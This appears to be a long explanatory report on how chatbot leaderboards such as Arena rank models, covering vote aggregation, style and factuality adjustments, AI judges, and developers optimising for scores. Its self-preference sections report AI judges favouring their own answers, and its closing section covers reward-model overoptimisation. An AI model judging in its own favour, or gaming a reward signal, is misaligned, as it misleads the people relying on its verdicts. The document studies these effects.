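Jung and colleagues then ranked the models separately for each of the 53 topics. The ranking for home maintenance was almost the same as the overall ranking, with a correlation above 0.93, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics.

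Some prompts hardly test anything. More than 1,000 were just a greeting such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner 79% of the time. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question they share as a test.

Arena publishes separate rankings that address part of this problem. In 2025 LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a ranking for the hardest 5.5% of prompts and eight for occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare. The medical ranking would be more useful than the overall one to the patient who wants to stop a medicine. But it would still combine patients' questions with those of medical students, and include votes from people who can't tell which answer is safe.

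### Slight and strong preferences

In the medicine example, visitors preferred the warm Answer B to the cautious Answer A by 60 to 40. If that split between the two chatbots held over many prompts, the warmer one would lead by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points.

The same 70-point gap can come from very different groups of voters. Every voter might find the two chatbots nearly equal and pick the warmer one 60% of the time, or 60% of voters might always pick it and 40% never. If one person's vote changes from one occasion to the next, that suggests a weak preference. The Bradley–Terry model treats split votes across the whole crowd the same way, so it scores a divided public the same as one in which everyone has a weak preference.

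It also gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer model A and gain 1 unit of benefit from using it instead of model B, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and lose 10 units if they use A. A still leads by 70 points, even though giving everyone A instead of B lowers the average benefit by 3.4 units (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4).

Counting votes equally still makes sense because there is no agreed unit for comparing how strongly different people feel, and voters who could report the strength of their preferences would be tempted to exaggerate it. But equal votes don't show whether a 60–40 split is harmless or damaging.

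Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the general problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. Their example is an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government award for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. That slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms those who need the grant to afford college. The hidden context in this example is family income. Other kinds include the voter's mood, or whether a rater was told to look for helpfulness or for safety.

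Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough votes spread evenly over all pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of elections. An option's Borda count is its average share of the votes against each of the others. Chiang and colleagues weighted Arena's votes as if every pair of models had met equally often, so the theorem applies closely to the method they described.

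The Borda count, which scores each model by its average win rate against the others, can rank a model above one that most voters prefer. If 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, for an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B is rated higher. Without C, A would lead B by about 70 Elo points.

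B is arguably the better choice for this electorate, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. A Borda count can therefore reflect some of the strength of preference that a two-way vote misses. But it does so here only because C was included, and the order of two leading models shouldn't depend on which weaker models developers have entered. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that a Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, a supporter of A would help A by voting for C over B.

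They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tried this on data in which some raters compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Wide ranges showed where the two aims conflicted, which a single averaged score would have hidden.

### Who votes

Arena's visitors choose whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote, and its *FAQ* invites them to vote as often as they like. Angelopoulos compares Arena to a democracy, calling voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people", but a democracy has a list of eligible voters and gives each of them one vote.

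Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying the latest models. Of the conversations they had collected by January 2024, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language made up as much as 2%. Arena now describes its voters as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. It has more than 10 million visitors a month, so its voters are probably a broader group now, but the large share of programming prompts in 2025 suggests that people who build software were still overrepresented.

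Little is known about how Arena's voters differ from other people who use chatbots. Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, as they could with the surveys Santurkar and colleagues used. Researchers can't do this for Arena because they don't know its voters' age, income and occupation. Fradkin and colleagues point out that the public data link only some votes to the same person, and mostly within one sitting.

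Who votes matters most where people disagree about values. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. In 81 of the comparisons that produced a winner, one answer took a side and the other set out several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, which is too close to half to show a general preference in such a small sample. Different voters might have chosen differently, which would have changed the ratings.

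### Rankings for people who disagree

Recording who gave each judgement is one way to keep such differences visible. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM, a 2024 dataset built to study how feedback on chatbots varies between individuals and cultures. According to Bakshi and colleagues, who reused it, 1,396 people rated two to four answers at a time from 21 models of late 2023. Ratings keep some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, which votes discard. The models are long out of date, so PRISM is now more useful for studying how people differ than for choosing a chatbot.

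*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single ranking but changes its goal. In its example, 60% of voters rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them from f to a. The model with the earlier letter wins every pair 60–40, so the Bradley–Terry order is a, b, c, d, e, f. The top three are therefore the majority's favorites and the three models that the other 40% like least.

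A second electorate in the paper has ten equal groups with ten different rankings, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Its pairwise results are identical to the first electorate's. A calculation based only on pairwise totals therefore cannot distinguish an electorate that the top three serves well from one in which it leaves out two people in five.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability: no more than 1/k of users should prefer any given model outside a leaderboard's top k to every model in it. In the divided electorate, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than one third, so f should move up. Using data derived from Arena, they show that Bradley–Terry rankings can violate this standard and that their own method comes much closer to meeting it.

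Their method needs several comparisons from each voter, more than Arena does, to learn which preferences go together. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of models chosen. The 90,000 users in Chiang and colleagues' early data had cast fewer than three votes each on average. The mathematical guarantee is also weak, because it allows up to about 16/k of users to be dissatisfied. That limit is above 100% for a top three, so the case for the method rests on its better results in simulations.

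Jung and colleagues' interactive leaderboard lets readers choose topics, set how much each one counts, and read the underlying prompts. A company building a tutoring app could drop the programming prompts and give history more weight. Ten practitioners tried it, which is enough to show that people can use such a tool but not that it helps them choose better models. The tool also changes only the mix of prompts, so the votes still come from the same crowd.

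### What personal rankings would be worth

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much people would gain if each had the language model that suited them. They used 115,396 Arena votes to build a statistical model of what voters like in an answer and how much voters differ. The features in the model included accuracy as scored by an AI judge, length, tables, emoji and links. They then collected answers from ten language models to 4,916 prompts and predicted which answers 1,000 simulated users would prefer.

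Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the ten models for the average user. Choosing the best answer to each prompt for the average user beat it only 54% of the time. Choosing based on the individual user's tastes beat it 65% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 108 points. No model came close to suiting everyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best choice for 29% of combinations of user and prompt, and if each user had to use one model for everything, 53% would be better off with a model other than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

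The users behind these results often have opposing tastes. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% prefer one without, and about 46% dislike emoji. The models that suited individual users also averaged lower on an index of capability benchmarks, at 63 compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of the gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. When Fradkin and colleagues generated ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and picked the best one for each user, the chosen answer won 61% of the time. A service that picked a model before seeing any answers, using only the prompt and 40 of the user's past choices, won 54% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 68% of the time when told about the user's tastes, but 42% of that benefit came from adding links, which raise an answer's calculated score whether or not they work.

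All of these win rates are predictions made without new votes. They also assume that each person's tastes are stable. Because the data rarely cover one voter for long, a person who wants a table today and plain text tomorrow looks the same as two people with fixed and opposite tastes. If much of the variation comes from individuals changing their minds, knowing the user helps less than the 65% figure suggests.

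A personal ranking would also reflect tastes that don't serve the user. In the estimates, 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. Someone who always votes for the warmest reply would get more answers like Answer B.

### The case for one public score

A single score puts 427 models from competing companies on one scale that buyers, journalists and rival developers can all consult. If everyone had their own ranking instead, nobody could say whether this year's models were better liked than last year's. The common scale is also fairly robust, since correcting for near-copies barely changed the order.

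Arena's prompts are another advantage. A fixed benchmark becomes less reliable when its questions leak into training data, but Arena's visitors keep writing new ones. They ask about things they want to know, in their own words, and many of their questions have no answer key. This is Chiang and colleagues' main argument for the platform, and it holds even if the visitors aren't typical.

Arena's voters are reasonably careful on the whole. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. The students agreed with Arena's voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Most of the gap came from voters overlooking factual errors.

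LMArena has also published samples of the votes and the code that calculates the ratings, which is how outsiders found most of the faults described here. Developers who release one default model to millions of people have to weigh those people's preferences against each other, and few publish how they do it.

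## What do human voters and AI judges reward?

In the medicine example, visitors preferred the longer, warmer answer. A single vote doesn't show whether the visitor chose that answer for its length, its warmth or its week-by-week plan, but researchers can look for features that winning answers share across many votes.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected human votes on data analysis reports. The platform works much like Arena, except that users upload their own data and compare two complete reports, which average 13 pages. Over 2,038 votes, the report with more words won 68.3% of the time. Stronger models may write more, so Sun and colleagues put nine features into one regression along with the identities of the two models. Figures, tables and running time still predicted the winner. A report with one standard deviation more figures had 1.68 times the odds of winning. The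 number of words no longer detectably predicted the winner (an odds multiplier of 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.26). Among votes that came with reasons, 60.9% cited completeness and 48.5% cited accuracy.

### Adjusting votes for style

Since August 2024, Arena has offered a version of its ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, which it calls style control. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe it as the usual Bradley–Terry calculation with extra variables:

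log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here β is a model's strength, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. The four style features are length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, z is the difference in word count divided by the two answers' combined word count, so a 20-word difference gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 words, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

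The calculation can separate a model from its style because every model writes long answers to some prompts and short ones to others. If models win more often when their answers are unusually long compared with their opponents', γ for length rises and the ratings of wordy models fall. Suppose an answer wins 60% of votes against an otherwise equal one half its length. If two models tie 50–50 but one always writes twice as much, the adjustment would put the terser one about 70 points ahead.

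Length mattered most. When Li and colleagues applied the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the features.

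The adjusted ratings estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, but they rely on ordinary votes, not an experiment. Li and colleagues warn that length can correlate with quality. An answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right, and the regression may attribute the benefit of those steps to length. The *DSArena* results are another reason for caution, because the advantage of wordier reports disappeared once the regression included running time, figures and tables.

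Arena also defends rewarding style, arguing that clear formatting and good prose are part of communicating well and that the real danger is polish that hides errors. This is a good reason not to treat the style-controlled ranking as the true one. A patient who has to reduce a dose over several weeks is better off with a clear table than with a dense paragraph containing the same facts. But the table is harmful if its doses are wrong, and neither length nor formatting shows whether they are.

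### Checking the claims

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Arena samples comparisons, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps only those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A president's age qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance or a detail from an invented story doesn't.

AI agents then search the web for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena corrects the estimates using claims whose truth it has already established, so that claims rated at 80% should turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Averaging over an answer's claims gives it a truth score, t. The factuality result of a battle is

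result for A = σ((t_A − t_B) / T),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. T sets how much a given gap counts, and Arena chooses it so that these results vary as much as human votes do.

The composite rating then has to fit two sets of results at once. Arena looks for the ratings that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality results,

plus a small term that steadies the estimates. The default w is 0.25. At 0 the ranking would depend only on votes, and at 1 only on facts.

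The study covered about 130,000 battles in the Text Arena and 40,000 in the Search Arena, where models can look things up, and labelled more than 2 million claims. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles. Text answers averaged five such claims, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

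Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell steeply. Google's most accurate models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Across all models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, so a high place in the ordinary ranking is poor evidence that a model gets its facts right. The real correlation could be somewhat stronger, because mistakes in the fact-checking would weaken the measured one.

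An answer with no checkable claims can't lose on factuality. It ties if its opponent's claims are true on the whole and wins if they are false on the whole. When neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the vote counts. Arena wants the factuality part of the score to capture the harm of confident false statements, and relies on voters to punish answers that avoid the question. Penalising answers for making no checkable claims would also encourage models to insert facts into a poem or a message of condolence.

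Averaging also encourages cautious answers, because one safe claim earns a better truth score than ten useful claims of which nine are true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges this, calls the checking "very pedantic", and argues that only someone facing extremely high stakes would prefer the safer answer. The truth score's 25% weight is a compromise, and a patient could reasonably want it to be higher.

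The checkers can also make mistakes. A claim may lose its context when the software extracts it from an answer, so a statement about one medicine may look like a statement about all medicines. Web pages may be out of date or contain errors copied from other pages, and an agent may share a misconception with the model it is checking. Arena's correction makes the probabilities right on average, but they could still be too high for one subject and too low for another.

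Answer B in the medicine example might easily pass the check. Most of its factual statements could be true, and its worst fault is a plan that begins tonight, which is advice rather than a checkable claim.

### Voters became harder to please

When users complain that a chatbot has got worse, the model may have changed or their own standards may have risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separates the two explanations using 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses only pairs of models with fixed versions, either dated releases that the company promised not to alter or models that anyone could download. If votes on the same pair changed, the cause therefore had to be the voters, their prompts or the way the models were served.

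Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied votes for "both are bad", which they argue people cast when even the better answer falls below their personal threshold. These votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share rose in all fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

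Harder prompts don't seem to explain the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts alone. It also continued between changes to Arena's interface. Individual voters, identified only by network address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote on the same pair. Voters may have raised their thresholds or learned to spot more flaws, but the data can't separate these explanations.

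Choices between the two answers were steadier. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend during 2024. It had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes and models.

Absolute verdicts from different dates therefore aren't comparable. By Arena's ratings, an average model from August 2024 would beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end, so anyone tracking that figure would have missed the improvement. A company that monitors complaints could likewise conclude that an unchanged product was getting worse. Keeping some fixed models in circulation helps correct for this drift. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend on a model's own pairs shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

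Bradley–Terry ratings are safer, but rising standards can still distort the gaps between models if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose 64% of votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets two thirds of them. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, the stronger one leads by about 75 points. At the rate in the study, the share of votes that pick a winner would fall to 50% in about nine months. The lead would then shrink to 58 points, even if the stronger model still got two thirds of those votes.

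### How closely AI judges agree with people

Human votes take time to collect, and expert ratings are expensive. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two language models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Researchers typically give an AI judge the question and two unlabelled answers, and ask it to name the better one or call a tie. Judges can favor an answer because of its position, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, switching the order of the answers the second time.

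Yang and colleagues report that on MT-Bench, a 2023 test of conversational ability, GPT-4 agreed with people 80–85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (81–82%). In *DSArena*, where the reports are long and technical, three 2026 models agreed with users in only 66–67% of 500 comparisons. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges with nine methods for reducing bias, and the best combination reached 71.0% agreement.

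The last two figures are less alike than they look because their rates of chance agreement differ. Soumik reports a kappa of 0.549, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement of about 36%, as can happen when a tie is one of the options. *DSArena* users had to choose one of two reports, so a judge that guessed would agree with them half the time. The 67% agreement in *DSArena* therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33.

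AI judges reward some of the same features as people, often more strongly. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, human annotators preferred the longer answer in about 60% of comparisons, and ten of twelve AI judges favored length more strongly. When people called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time. Soumik also found that Llama and two Gemini models favored longer answers, but GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. Formatting affected all five judges more than the order of the answers did, and they mostly favored formatted text over plain prose.

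Rewriting an answer gives stronger evidence of what judges reward than comparing answers that already differ. When researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 39.4% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). GPT-4o is an old model, so the figure may not apply to newer judges.

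In data analysis, presentation seems to sway people more than it sways recent AI judges. In *DSArena*, users picked the report with more figures in 69.7% of comparisons, while the judges did so in 56.7% on average. Sun and colleagues also found 37 comparisons in which one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report 68–78% of the time, and users only 40.5%. But the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so their higher rates partly reflect agreement with themselves.

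### Self-preference

AI judges also tend to favor their own answers, and they may be right to, since a strong model often has the better answer. To tell when the preference is justified, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, general-knowledge and programming questions whose answers they could check. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful when the reverse is true.

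Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On mathematics problems where exactly one answer was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Judges favored their own wrong answers less when they could reason at length before deciding.

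The model may favor its own work, but the 86% could also arise because it repeats the mistakes it made while solving a problem when it judges the answer. It would then accept the same wrong answer from any other model. Showing the judge another model's answer with the same error would help separate the two explanations. Both are a problem for a leaderboard, because the judge would overrate models that share its errors, including itself.

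Yang and colleagues measured how strongly AI judges favor their own answers to open-ended questions. Such questions have no answer key, so they used pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models on a ten-point scale, and two answers to the same question counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline from pairs without its answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some of the best at telling good answers from bad still strongly favored their own. Having the models compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

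The method relies on two AI judges to decide which answers are equal in quality. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, with an emphasis on close calls, and their groupings matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. Some of the apparent bias could therefore come from real differences in quality that the two judges missed.

AI judges favour their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Part of this gap exists because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes everyone else's down. If all eight had the same bias, each would be raising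 its own answers by about 1.07 places. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. A likely explanation, from Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, is that leading models can recognise their own unlabelled writing.

In September 2026, Arena compared AI judges with human voters and reported that those judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a judge that favored its own answers by that much would choose them in 68%. Using human votes as the baseline accounts for cases where people also think the model's answer is better. But if a judge correctly chooses its own answer because it caught an error in the other one that voters missed, that choice would count as self-preference.

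*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, compared judges' scores with human scores for answers from three families of models and found no significant favoritism towards any judge's own family. Leaving a judge's own model out of the ranking is a sensible precaution but may not be enough, because Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favor models trained on the output of a model related to the judge, and that this bias is harder to detect.

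### What a high agreement rate validates

An AI judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is useful for predicting how similar people would vote on similar prompts, but that agreement doesn't establish that the votes or the judge's verdicts measure quality. If people and the judge both favor longer answers, their shared bias increases the agreement. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

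The agreement rate also reveals little about which comparisons the judge gets wrong. Random errors would mostly shrink the gaps between models, but a consistent preference can change their order. When Sun and colleagues built separate rankings from the same 500 comparisons, the three judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. Each model appeared about 83 times on average, so chance explains some of the difference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias towards length in three of four AI judges, and warns that a single accuracy figure can hide such differences between judges.

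A judge's bias towards itself can be especially hard to see from its overall agreement with people. Suppose a judge ranks 20 models, including itself, and every pair meets equally often. The judge then appears as a competitor in 10% of comparisons. In those, people choose it half the time, and it agrees with them 70% of the time, with every error in its own favor. If it agrees with people on 80% of the other comparisons, its overall agreement is still 79%. But it gives itself the win in 80% of its own comparisons instead of 50%, a difference of about 240 rating points against an average opponent.

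## What happens when developers optimise for preference scores?

A bias towards long answers can distort a ranking even if nobody tries to exploit it. But rankings affect sales and investment, so developers have good reason to look for anything that raises their scores. Goodhart's law describes the usual result, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Developers can test several versions of a model and publish the one that scores best, or train a model until its answers score higher. How much harm this does depends on the errors in the score. If the errors are random, picking the top scorer inflates the published score but doesn't make the model worse. If certain answers consistently score too high, a developer who optimises hard enough for the score will get more of those answers, and the model can get worse while its score rises.

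### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1,400, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-rated variant will score about 1,415 on average. A developer who publishes that variant gains about 15 points without improving the model. The expected gain is about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27.

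An error of 10 points is realistic. For evenly matched models, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a standard error of roughly 347/√n points after n votes, ignoring ties, which is 10 points at about 1,200 votes. A 15-point advantage raises a model's win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%, but it could move the model up several places, because the top fifteen models on Arena's text leaderboard in November were within 34 points of each other.

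If Arena discarded the test votes and collected new ones, the winner's expected rating would return to 1,400, because luck in the test votes doesn't affect new votes. If it pooled the test votes with an equal number of new ones, the bias would halve.

In practice, variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the measurement error, the winner will score about 22 points above the family's average, and half of that lead will be due to luck.

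Fixed benchmarks have the same problem, but luck matters less because similar variants tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions. On Arena, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so even identical copies can receive different ratings. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by fixed tests, and found that 391 were too small to be statistically convincing, even before correcting for hidden variants.

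### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of letting a few large companies benefit from this kind of selection. Its data came from several sources and covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

To find unannounced tests, *The Leaderboard Illusion* collected about 5,800 head-to-head model comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. It counted 27 privately tested variants from Meta, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

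Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much a developer could gain this way. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve of arbitrary width, so the result depended on that choice rather than on Arena's data. LMArena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

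The simple formula supports LMArena's position on how much luck inflates scores. After 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. Still, 11 points is more than the top model's 7-point lead in November.

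Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish only its better result benefits from ordinary noise.

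LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It answered the charge that private testing was an unstated policy by saying that the rules had been public since March 2024. The policy from LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the platform, does have a section on unreleased models. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear about this.

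### Access to votes and prompts

Testing on Arena also gives developers data, since they see the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the small company Reka took part in more than 3.3%.

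LMArena disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, saying the figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about whether "open" includes open-weight models. Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and adding their figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer using them.

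Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data in the training mix. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found little benefit on other tasks.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts graded by an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would favour the model by a comparable margin. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation found across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is stronger evidence that developers can train for this style of prompt and judgement than it is of how many places they would gain on the public leaderboard.

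### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena had adopted some of them by 30 April 2026, the date of its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive the results for unreleased variants privately and may withdraw a variant during testing |
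| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | All developers may test several, with no fixed limit beyond Arena's capacity |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments such as more battles for new and leading models |
| Disclose which models have been retired | A public list of all retired models |

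The most important change reduces the effect of luck. If a developer tested a model before releasing it, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. If these new votes greatly outnumber the old ones, they remove most of the advantage that came from luck. The rest of the advantage is real and remains, because a developer with many variants can still find out which one voters like best. LMArena says that when testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", which is true to the extent that voters prefer what is good for them.

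*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further safeguard against luck, which would require each developer to rank its own models before the results come in. Where the votes contradicted that order, the models involved would all receive the lowest of their scores. A second copy of a model could then no longer help by scoring higher through luck. Hays and colleagues proved that the most a developer could gain by submitting copies shrinks as votes accumulate. In simulations based on Arena data, the method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers ranked some of their own models wrongly.

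### The Llama 4 case

A score can also be accurate but belong to a different model from the one people use. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", but the model people could download was a different version. On 8 April 2025, LMArena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that the model on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025).

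LMArena published more than 2,000 of the customised model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The ordinary version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

Meta told journalists that it experiments with many variants. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its model experimental but had not mentioned that the result did not apply to the free version. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's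 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Arena's current policy addresses part of this problem. Developers who launch a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### Training against a reward model

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer a model produces during training, so they use a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise a model too heavily for the reward model's scores.

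Human ratings on this scale would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used those labels to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score, called the proxy reward, and used the large model's score, called the "gold" reward, as a stand-in for true quality.

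One way to optimise is best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. As n grows, the chosen answers become less typical of the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they have moved. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward follows

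R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β.

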